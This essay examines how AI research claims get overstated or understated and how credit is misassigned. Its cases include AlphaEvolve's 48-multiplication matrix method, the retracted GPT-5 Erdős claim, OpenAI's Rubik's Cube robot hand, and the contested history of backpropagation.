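Fast methods for small matrices are mainly useful as recipes for large ones. A program cuts a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks and applies the small method as if each block were a number. Each multiplication in the recipe then becomes a multiplication of two smaller matrices, and the program can apply the recipe to those in turn. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's work on blocks, but Winograd's and Waksman's formulas give wrong answers because they swap the order of blocks within a product.

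If a matrix has N = 4ᵏ rows, the program can apply the recipe k times. Each round multiplies the number of products by 48, so the total is 48ᵏ, which equals N raised to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.793. With 49 multiplications, the exponent is about 2.807. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which take six rounds, using 48 instead of 49 saves about 12% of the multiplications.

The saving in total work is smaller, because the new method needs more additions. According to MaplePrimes, the published scheme uses 1,264 additions and the equivalent version of Strassen's uses 318, before either is simplified. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, have since reduced the additions and other minor operations to 204. But by their formulas, the method does less total work than a standard version of Strassen's only when matrices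 have around a million rows.

Strassen's exponent was also not the lowest known. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives the best bound as 2.371177, and Coppersmith and Winograd had already proved a bound below 2.376 in 1990. The methods behind such bounds are faster only for impractically large matrices, but Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* still described Strassen's algorithm as "the fastest-known method", which it had not been for decades.

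So the claim needs to specify that the method works when the entries don't commute. To find earlier work that meets this condition, a reader needs to search with the specialists' terms, such as "tensor rank" or "bilinear complexity", and their notation for a 48-multiplication scheme, (4,4,4;48). The coefficients of such a scheme must satisfy 4,096 equations, known as the Brent equations.

The abstract of Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations* (2024) lists a (4,4,4;48) algorithm, which multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The journal received the paper in March 2024, fourteen months before DeepMind's announcement. The title doesn't mention matrices. A second paper by Kaporin that year, *Finding complex-valued solutions to the Brent equations*, also reports 48 multiplications but calls them "active multiplications", while DeepMind's researchers wrote "scalar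 multiplications".

Kaporin solved the equations numerically, so one could argue about whether his scheme counts as an earlier result. The references in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* include his own check that the scheme is exact "up to the floating point tolerance", that is, up to rounding error. Specialists have nonetheless treated it as an earlier result. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic acknowledge it as a similar result in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

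The two schemes are different, however. Dumas and his two co-authors transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme, which uses complex numbers, into one that uses only fractions. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that no transformation of the same kind can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme, even if any real numbers are allowed. AlphaEvolve therefore found a new method that matches the count Kaporin had already reached, and its method has proved more useful.

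| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works | Exponent if repeated on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Everywhere | 3 |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Entries that commute | Can't be repeated |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | 2.807 |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Entries that commute, with halving | Can't be repeated |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | 2.777 |
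| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.793 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers, and after conversion any system with halving | 2.793 |

The result from AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, applies to the binary arithmetic used in some computer codes, which is one reason the 2025 claim needed the words "in this setting".

DeepMind's claims varied in strength. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting", which is close to saying that it knew of no better one. The white paper's abstract claimed a "first improvement" without that caution. MaplePrimes quotes a stronger sentence from the white paper, which called AlphaEvolve "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4×4 matrices. To a specialist, the word "rank" excludes Winograd's and Waksman's formulas, but the post complains that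 other readers would think nobody had ever multiplied such matrices with 48 multiplications. Kaporin's paper contradicts the sentence even on the specialist's reading.

If the team had searched and missed Kaporin, it could fairly have written, "We know of no earlier 48-multiplication method that works when the entries don't commute." A writer today should say that AlphaEvolve found a new method with one multiplication fewer than Strassen's, that the method also works on large matrices block by block, and that Kaporin had published a different 48-multiplication method in 2024.

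Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who said he was no expert on the problem, didn't mention Kaporin's earlier work or Winograd's formula either. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he criticised hype in the announcement and doubted that the matrix method was worth much. He pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method might need anywhere from 50 to 144 on ordinary matrices. Dumas and his co-authors removed that objection the same month by getting rid of the complex numbers.

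The claim then reached teaching material. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result a "historical breakthrough" and the first rank-48 algorithm over the complex numbers "and also the real field". This leaves out Kaporin and credits AlphaEvolve with the conversion to real numbers. The University of Lille's catalogue of such algorithms correctly lists the original scheme under AlphaEvolve's name and the version without complex numbers under Dumas's.

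### Ten "open" Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on X that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said they had all been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed him.

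Weil's post described ten problems as "previously unsolved", but Bloom's site had only listed them as open. Bloom uses "open" to mean "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted by Slashdot. GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the ten problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

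Bloom was the obvious specialist to ask, and one message to him before posting would have prevented the mistake. A list of open problems records what its keeper knows at the time, so it can suggest that a result is new but cannot replace a literature search.

Some of the criticism went too far the other way. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2025) said that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. According to Bloom, the model had found references, and it was Weil who presented them as new solutions. Finding ten papers that Bloom had missed when compiling the list is useful, and it is the part of a novelty check that people do worst, since the relevant paper may have a title like Kaporin's.

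### The unit distance conjecture

Seven months later OpenAI announced a result on another Erdős problem, and this one was new. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and cleverer arrangements give somewhat more. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

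An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a digest of the company's post, reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small makes the conjecture false, because it doesn't shrink as n grows.

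The evidence that the problem was open went beyond one person's list. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 reference book that calls it "possibly the best known" problem in combinatorial geometry. Specialists had worked on it for almost eighty years, so they were far less likely to have overlooked a solution than they would be for an obscure problem listed on a website. OpenAI also asked specialists before it published. According to Summarised Essays, Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

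The result was new, but it relied on existing mathematical tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says only that their application to this problem appears to be novel. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that carry over to other problems. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine, "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

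## Saying how far the result reaches, and in what words

A writer who knows what an experiment showed, and that the result is new, can still overstate how far it reaches. Every experiment covers particular systems, test questions and dates, but readers want to know what to expect elsewhere. Much of this overstatement comes from small changes of grammar that look like ordinary editing.

### From one test to a general claim

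Suppose the team in the invented X-ray study writes, "Our network labelled 93% of 5,000 test scans correctly." A press officer drops the 5,000 scans because the number means little to outsiders, which also removes any hint that the scans came from a few hospitals. A reporter then changes "labelled", which describes what happened on those scans, to "labels", which implies that the network will do as well on any future scan, including scans from portable machines.

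"The network" also tends to become "AI". "AI detects pneumonia" is what linguists call a generic, like "ducks lay eggs". Such sentences contain no "all" or "most", and people accept the one about ducks although male ducks lay no eggs. One good network is enough to make "AI detects pneumonia" sound true, and another network's failure doesn't refute it, but a patient will probably hear it as a statement about the software at the local hospital.

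The largest leap a writer can make is from reporting performance on a task to claiming an ability. The network sorted images into two groups, but "diagnoses pneumonia" describes the work of a doctor, who also listens to the chest, asks about the fever and decides whether an X-ray is worth taking. Lipton and Steinhardt made the same kind of objection to "dermatologist-level".

An overstated sentence can be repaired by undoing these changes one at a time.

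| Sentence | What the change repairs |
|---|---|
| AI can now diagnose pneumonia with 93% accuracy. | (Starting point) |
| A university hospital's network can now diagnose pneumonia with 93% accuracy. | Nobody tested other systems |
| A university hospital's network can now label chest X-rays for pneumonia with 93% accuracy. | The test covered one task |
| A university hospital's network correctly labelled 93% of 5,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. | The result is an event with a size |
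| The same, adding "but only 81% of those from portable machines". | Accuracy depends on the scanner |
| The same, adding "about one and a half points more than a strong older method". | Most of the accuracy isn't new |

The last version is too long for a headline, so the writer has to cut it. I would keep the system, the task and whichever condition would change a reader's decision. For a clinic with portable scanners, that is the 81% figure. Checklists for journalists include much the same details.

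General statements in the present tense are sometimes right. "Forty-eight multiplications are enough" describes a theorem, which will still hold next year under the same conditions. Writers can also justify a broader claim about a trained network if people test it in many hospitals and on many machines.

### The robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

On 15 October 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained two neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube with a human-like robot hand". The post, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand*, came with a video and a paper of the same title.

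"Solve" can mean working out which turns will restore the cube's colours, or physically making those turns. Kociemba's algorithm, a standard program, worked out the turns. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. The other moved the fingers through the program's list of steps, either flipping the whole cube to bring a new face to the top or giving the top face a quarter turn. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) state plainly in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the paper behind the post, that the problem they worked on was sensing and control.

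The cube is hard to handle, and the networks trained entirely in simulation, though no simulation matches the friction and springiness of a real cube. OpenAI used a method called automatic domain randomisation, which began with a single simulated setting. Whenever the network did well enough, the training program made the next round harder by widening the range of cube sizes, weights, finger friction and other properties. To handle such a variety of cubes, a network has to adjust to whichever one it holds, and it can adjust to a real cube in the same way.

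Akkaya and colleagues tested the system by having the hand start with a solved cube and perform a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. This is as difficult as undoing the scramble, and it meant they did not have to scramble a cube correctly before every trial. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step. They ran ten trials of each version of the system.

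| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic variations, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic variations, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic variations, months, best network | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
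| The same best network | Cameras alone | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The post gave success rates of 60% and 20% near the top and admitted that the robot hadn't perfected its technique. It did not say there that both figures came from a cube with electronic sensors inside, which it listed only as one of several prototypes on the way to a regular cube. A reader would naturally apply the 60% to an ordinary cube, for which the rate was 20%.

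OpenAI's description of the 26-turn case as "maximally difficult" is misleading too. Akkaya and colleagues drew that scramble at random with the official competition software, and they report that only about three positions of the cube need 26 quarter turns. A random scramble is almost certainly not one of them, so 26 must be the number of turns in the sequence the hand followed, not the minimum needed. The 60% figure is for half of this scramble, or 15 turns. A properly shuffled cube probably falls between the two cases. Even the robotics blogger Irpan (2019), who sensibly wrote that the system solved the cube "reasonably often", gave 60% as the rate for "average scrambles".

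The sample is also small. By a standard calculation, two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

A smaller slip concerns the hand's sturdiness. The researchers tied fingers together, put a rubber glove on the hand and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They didn't measure the effect, and wrote in the paper that the hand could still perform "multiple" turns and flips, which became "most" in the post.

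Some headlines went further. The *Washington Post* wrote that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own – just like a human", according to The Next Web. MIT Technology Review ran a similar headline, *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, although the article explains that the achievement was dexterity.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just published a book criticising current AI, started the public argument. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports his complaints that the solution came from an existing algorithm, the success rate was low, the skill had not carried over to other objects, and the researchers had modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus called the work "impressive, but mischaracterized" and proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning", which names the trial-and-error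 training method.

Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, conceded that results without sensors were weaker. When Marcus wrote that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The paper reports no successes in ten such trials, so Marcus was right on the published evidence, though Zaremba may have been thinking of other attempts. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton called the research interesting but disliked "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

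Marcus's complaint about other objects needs a qualification, because Akkaya and colleagues used the same training method to turn a plain block in the hand. The method therefore worked on two objects, although each network learned only one task. In OpenAI's defense, its post also named Kociemba's algorithm and gave the failure rates. The most popular comment on one Reddit thread called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post".

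But readers did misunderstand. Even Wiltz's article, which warns against exaggeration, says that OpenAI taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube", though Kociemba's algorithm supplied those. OpenAI could easily have chosen a better title. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* (2019) objected to another sentence, which said that children need several years to gain the dexterity to solve the cube one-handed. That is true of children, but putting it beside the robot implies a comparison that nobody ran.

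A fair version would be "A robot hand trained in simulation made enough turns to solve a lightly scrambled cube in six of ten attempts and a heavily scrambled one in two of ten. A standard program chose the moves, and sensors in the cube tracked them."

### AI against doctors

The same habits show up when researchers compare AI with doctors. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. In 61 of them, the researchers wrote in the abstract that the AI did at least as well as the clinicians.

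The study designs seldom supported such a broad claim. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that researchers collected the cases after planning the study, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The typical comparison group had four experts. The reviewers judged 58 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, yet only 31 said that further prospective work was needed. Results at high risk of bias can still be true, but the phrase "comparable to clinicians" leaves out that the network beat a handful of doctors on stored images, under conditions that may have favoured it.

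Much stronger evidence now exists for one use of AI, breast screening. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

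This result supports a fairly broad present-tense claim, that radiologists using such a system in a screening programme find more cancers. It would still be wrong to write "AI beats radiologists", because radiologists worked in both groups, or "AI screening saves lives", because establishing that would take years of follow-up.

### Summaries written by language models

Many people now learn what a paper found from a chatbot. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a finding covers, changed the past tense to the present, or turned the finding into a recommendation. "Patients in the trial improved" might become "patients improve" or "doctors should prescribe the treatment".

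Most models broadened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also reported that the models' summaries of medical research were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations than summaries written by people.

Writers who repeat "five times as likely" exaggerate the finding, because 4.85 is an odds ratio. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If human writers overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.2, which is a rate of 55%. The gap is still large, but that is less than three times the human rate.

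The human summaries used for comparison were also written by professionals for doctors. Those writers have reason to be careful, and a hurried press officer might do worse. The newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones. But all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages can't be applied to current chatbots without a new test.

### What word counts can and cannot show

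Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences. They used an existing scheme that groups these words by what they promote, such as novelty, importance, rigour or scale. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in arXiv papers outside machine learning.

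Rangarajan and Krishnan describe these words as overstating a result relative to its evidence. But their program did not assess the evidence, so it counted "novel" the same whether the method was new or thirty years old.

In *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), three people read 550 sentences from American medical grant abstracts, 50 for each of 11 adjectives to do with novelty, and judged whether each use was promotional. They judged all 50 uses of "groundbreaking" promotional, but only 36% of the uses of "novel" and 34% of those of "first", which often just marks order, as in "the first weeks of therapy". They disagreed about 119 of the sentences before discussing them. The percentages may not carry over from grant applications to NeurIPS papers, but the problem of telling promotional uses from plain ones surely does.

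Some words on such lists also have technical uses. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted 139 hype terms, including "robust", "efficient" and "key". In machine learning, a robust network is one that still works well when its inputs are disturbed, and a key is a component of the transformer design. A conference that publishes more work on robustness will therefore score higher for hype even if its authors boast no more than before.

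Cunningham and colleagues studied 17 million papers and found hype terms rising in all 23 fields, and rising faster since 2023. They link the acceleration to AI writing tools, which they detected by counting words that chatbots favour. This is plausible, and Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect the same. But some of the top chatbot words, such as "groundbreaking" and "meticulous", are also standard hype words, so part of the link comes from counting the same words twice.

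Counting sensational words also misses overstatement in plain language, such as "AI detects pneumonia" or "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand". A rising count is decent evidence that authors are promoting their work more, but it is little help in judging whether a particular claim is true.

### Names that promise too much

A program's name can make a task sound like an ability before anyone describes the work. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic here being the name a programmer gives to a piece of code as a reminder of its purpose. Someone who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he hoped to show. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) recount in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that McDermott suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it captured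 some part of understanding.

The test of replacing a name with a meaningless label also works on newer names. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" implies that Sapient's puzzle-solving network is hierarchical and that it reasons. If the network had been called something like G0034, readers would have had to ask what the hierarchy contributed. Later ablations found that it contributed little.

LaCroix, a philosopher, and his co-authors extend the complaint to words that have both a technical and an everyday sense. A researcher can write "agent" and mean a program that generates text, calls a tool, stores the output and repeats until some condition stops it, while readers picture something with aims of its own. If a critic objects, the researcher can say they meant only the technical sense, having already benefited from the everyday one. LaCroix and his co-authors call this "glosslighting", from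 "glossary" and "gaslighting", and argue that it feeds hype.

LaCroix and colleagues' most telling example is the word "reasoning". In the paper that made chain-of-thought prompting popular, Jason Wei and his co-authors got language models to write out intermediate steps before an answer. They explicitly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their title says that the technique "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues argue that quotation marks and footnotes don't excuse the word when everyone can foresee the misreading, though they don't accuse such authors of lying.

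LaCroix and colleagues argue from examples and didn't measure how many readers the words mislead. Some of their examples are stronger than others. They object to "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing. But they note that text-processing researchers were using the word in 1982 for complete misreadings that a program produced with no sign of trouble. "Error" doesn't convey that lack of warning, which is what a user most needs to know.

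The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that talk of wanting and believing is justified where it predicts behaviour well. People predict a chess computer's next move by asking what a player who wants to win would do, not by tracing its circuits, and they are usually right. LaCroix and colleagues grant that metaphors can help science. For example, psychologists' work on learning from reward inspired computer algorithms that later helped neuroscientists explain the signals of dopamine cells. But LaCroix and colleagues reply that such words were safer when mostly experts used them.

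I don't think banning mental words would help, because avoiding them can also mislead. A reader who knew only that OpenAI's o3 produces text one fragment at a time would hardly expect it to earn three A+s in law exams. A writer can instead ask what a word would lead a newcomer to expect. "Hallucinates" correctly leads people to expect confident falsehoods from a chatbot. But someone who hears that a robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's Cube will expect it to have learned which moves to make, when Kociemba's algorithm supplied them.

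### Underclaiming

Readers can also come away expecting too little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, argued that his colleagues had reacted to hype by making misleading or false claims about what their systems couldn't do.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading-comprehension test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. The finding was sound, but researchers kept citing it as a description of current technology after newer systems had become much harder to fool. Bowman also criticised papers that test a small or old model and then describe its failures as limits of the whole approach.

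He thought the damage could be serious. Researchers who are wrong about what systems can't do lose credibility, and they need it when they warn about biased software that screens job applicants. People who underestimate the technology will also prepare too little for its effects.

Writers can understate a result in the same way they hype one, by dropping the model's name and the year and using the present tense. The estimate that put GPT-4's bar-exam essays at the 15th percentile of those who passed then becomes "AI writes worse legal essays than most lawyers". Restoring the name and the year, 2023, fixes the sentence. Likewise, "hardly anyone has tested medical AI in real clinics" was a fair reading of the evidence in 2020, but anyone who writes it now, citing Nagendran and colleagues, leaves out the Swedish trial.

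Scott Alexander described a recurring pattern in the Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*. Someone releases an impressive system, and a critic, usually Marcus by Alexander's account, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. A few months or years later a larger system performs them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, called Alexander's argument true as far as it went. The critics' reports were useful because the failures were real at the time, but the critics were wrong to conclude from one model's failure that no model of its kind could succeed.

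A report of a failure needs the same details as a report of a success, including the system, its version, the date, the prompt and how often it failed. It is often easy to check whether the failure still happens, since anyone can put the same question to a current chatbot, but a single wrong answer from a free version proves little.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

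Todd counted his own forecasts among the failures. He had expected systems to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July.

This is one writer's scoring of one unusually fast period, and he had publicly argued for rapid progress. But the forecasts missed by so much that choosing different ones would probably not reverse the result. The result concerns the field as a whole, and a particular paper can still claim too much while systems improve faster than almost anyone expected, as Sapient's did for its hierarchy early in the same 18 months.

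## Dividing credit among inventors, rediscoverers and popularisers

Like claims about results, claims about people often go wrong through a single verb. In the hypothetical X-ray study, the hospital group "used" training on unlabelled scans, which was an earlier team's idea, so saying that it "developed" the method would be false. A fair sentence of credit states who did what and when, and whether the later people knew of the earlier ones.

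Credit for backpropagation is hard to assign. Several people found the method independently over about 25 years, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who usually gets the credit, has publicly turned it down.

### What the method does

To correct a network, the training program must calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation calculates all these effects in one backward sweep, whereas testing the weights one at a time in a network with a million weights would take a million extra runs for every correction. In a chain with an input of 2, a first weight of 3 and a second weight of 4, the signal becomes 6 and then 24. The program starts at the output. A tiny increase in the second weight raises the output by 6 times as much, because that weight multiplies a signal of 6. For the first weight, the program carries the 4 backwards and multiplies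 it by the input, which gives 8. In a large network, many paths lead from one weight to the output, so the program adds up their effects at each unit once and reuses the total for everything further back. The whole sweep takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

Leibniz wrote down the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies effects along a chain, in 1676. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) argues that the efficient way to apply the rule to a big network was still an invention, because there are many inefficient ways to do it. He is responding to people who conclude that Leibniz left nothing to invent.

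### Who contributed what

Engineers were the first to come close to backpropagation. From 1960, Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus worked on control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, and calculated backwards through a process one stage at a time. According to Schmidhuber, their methods did not handle links that skip a stage and did not save computation where connections are missing.

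In his 1970 master's thesis, Seppo Linnainmaa studied how rounding errors build up in a long computer calculation, and he included working code. Schmidhuber's post *Who invented backpropagation?* gives him priority for the efficient general method of backpropagation, "albeit without reference to NNs" (neural networks). The thesis was in Finnish and its title was about rounding errors, so a search for neural networks would have missed it. In an essay on the method's history, Yuxi Liu reports that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

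Paul Werbos had neural networks in mind from the start. Liu's account relies on a 1993 interview in which Werbos recalled working out the method at Harvard around 1971, partly by trying to turn Freud's ideas about psychic energy into equations. His thesis committee doubted that it would work. When he wrote up a simpler version, the committee agreed that it would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a model that forecast political change. The thesis discussed neural networks only briefly, and he did not explicitly propose the method for them until 1982. One researcher who borrowed the thesis later admitted losing it under the papers on his desk, and wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks.

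The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 while looking for a way to train networks with more than one layer. By Geoffrey Hinton's account, he first explained to Rumelhart why it wouldn't work. Hinton preferred his Boltzmann machine, a network that learns with the help of random noise, and came back to backpropagation only after a year of trying to make that machine train well. When his students refused to program the method, he did it himself over a weekend.

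Hinton's first test used a network with eight inputs, three units in the middle and eight outputs, which had to reproduce at the output whichever input was switched on. To do this, it had to encode the eight inputs in the three middle units. Hinton expected a code of ones and zeros, and when he didn't find one in the weights, he decided that the method had failed. Then he checked the error and found that it was zero, because the network had learned a code that used values in between.

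Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published such demonstrations in *Nature* in 1986. In one of them, a network learned the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. Some of its middle units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although nobody had supplied those categories. Earlier researchers had shown how to calculate the corrections, but the 1986 paper persuaded a large audience that a network corrected this way would find useful features by itself.

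| Who | Contribution | What they had not done |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus, from 1960 | Calculated backwards through a process, stage by stage | Handled arbitrary networks efficiently |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | The efficient general method, with code | Applied it to neural networks |
| Werbos, 1974 and 1982 | Used the method in forecasting, then proposed it for neural networks | Reached many readers |
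| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Rediscovered it, showed what networks learn with it and made it popular | Cited the earlier inventors |

The last row is open to dispute. Schmidhuber points out that Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician, proposed training many-layered networks by gradual correction in 1967 and, with a student, got a five-layer network to learn internal features. The method was less efficient, but the result weakens any claim that nobody had seen hidden layers learn before 1986. Rumelhart accepted that Amari had made the discovery independently, but told an interviewer that Amari "didn't do anything with it". That was too harsh if Schmidhuber's description of the experiment is right.

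Liu separates priority from "paternity", by which he means that later work descends from yours. He credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both, so he concludes that Werbos most deserves to be called the originator. The distinction is useful, but Werbos came before Rumelhart and after Linnainmaa, so he can have priority only for proposing to train neural networks with the general method, not for the method itself. Liu also says that Linnainmaa's thesis was never published, while Schmidhuber calls Linnainmaa the first to publish. A thesis in a university library is a dated document that others can check, which is enough to establish priority even though it reaches few readers.

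### How it became Hinton's invention

In 2019 the Honda Foundation gave Hinton its annual prize. Honda's press release said that he had "created a number of technologies", including the backpropagation algorithm. The University of Toronto, announcing the prize to its own professor, wrote that "Hinton and his collaborators developed the breakthrough approach" in 1986. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in a report that Hinton, "along with colleagues David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, solved this training problem". It added that some practitioners credited a Finnish mathematician in the 1960s. That puts Linnainmaa's thesis in the wrong decade and makes a documented fact sound like an opinion.

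The byline of the 1986 paper is Rumelhart, Hinton, Williams. McKinsey moved Hinton to the front, Toronto dropped the other two names, and Honda didn't mention any collaborators. Each version is only slightly shorter than the last. Lack of space is no excuse, because a lecture slide in the University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research* fits "Werbos 1974, Parker 1985, Rumelhart, Hinton, & Williams 1986" on one line. (David Parker was another independent discoverer.) The slide leaves out Linnainmaa, but no reader would conclude from it that one man invented the method.

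Schmidhuber objected to the Honda release in a 6,300-word critique in April 2020, and Hinton replied on Reddit. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reproduces the reply. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," Hinton wrote. He said Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. He called press reports that credited him with the invention "completely wrong" and said this was a rare case in which an academic feels he has received too much credit.

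Hinton did claim to have been the person to "clearly demonstrate that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations". This is much closer to the record, though "the person" leaves out Rumelhart and Williams. He described his role better in an interview for the University of Edinburgh, saying he was "involved in introducing backpropagation" and in showing that it learned good representations for words.

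Even Synced's careful article ends by wrongly crediting the 1986 paper with the term backpropagation and its general use in neural networks. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's designer, had written of "back-propagating" errors in 1962, though for a cruder procedure, and Werbos had proposed the modern method for neural networks in 1982.

### Schmidhuber's case

Schmidhuber has made such complaints for longer and more forcefully than anyone else. He spent much of his career at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and is best known for the LSTM, the network design that won the fair comparison of language models in 2018. He therefore has a stake in many of the disputes. In his 2022 history he writes that he considers it his duty to record the field's past even if this seems to imply a conflict of interest, since the most cited networks build on his team's work.

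His argument rests on a rule he stated in 2015. An inventor should get credit for inventing something, and a populariser for popularising it "(but not for inventing it)". Anyone who reinvents something in good faith and later learns of the original must at least say so.

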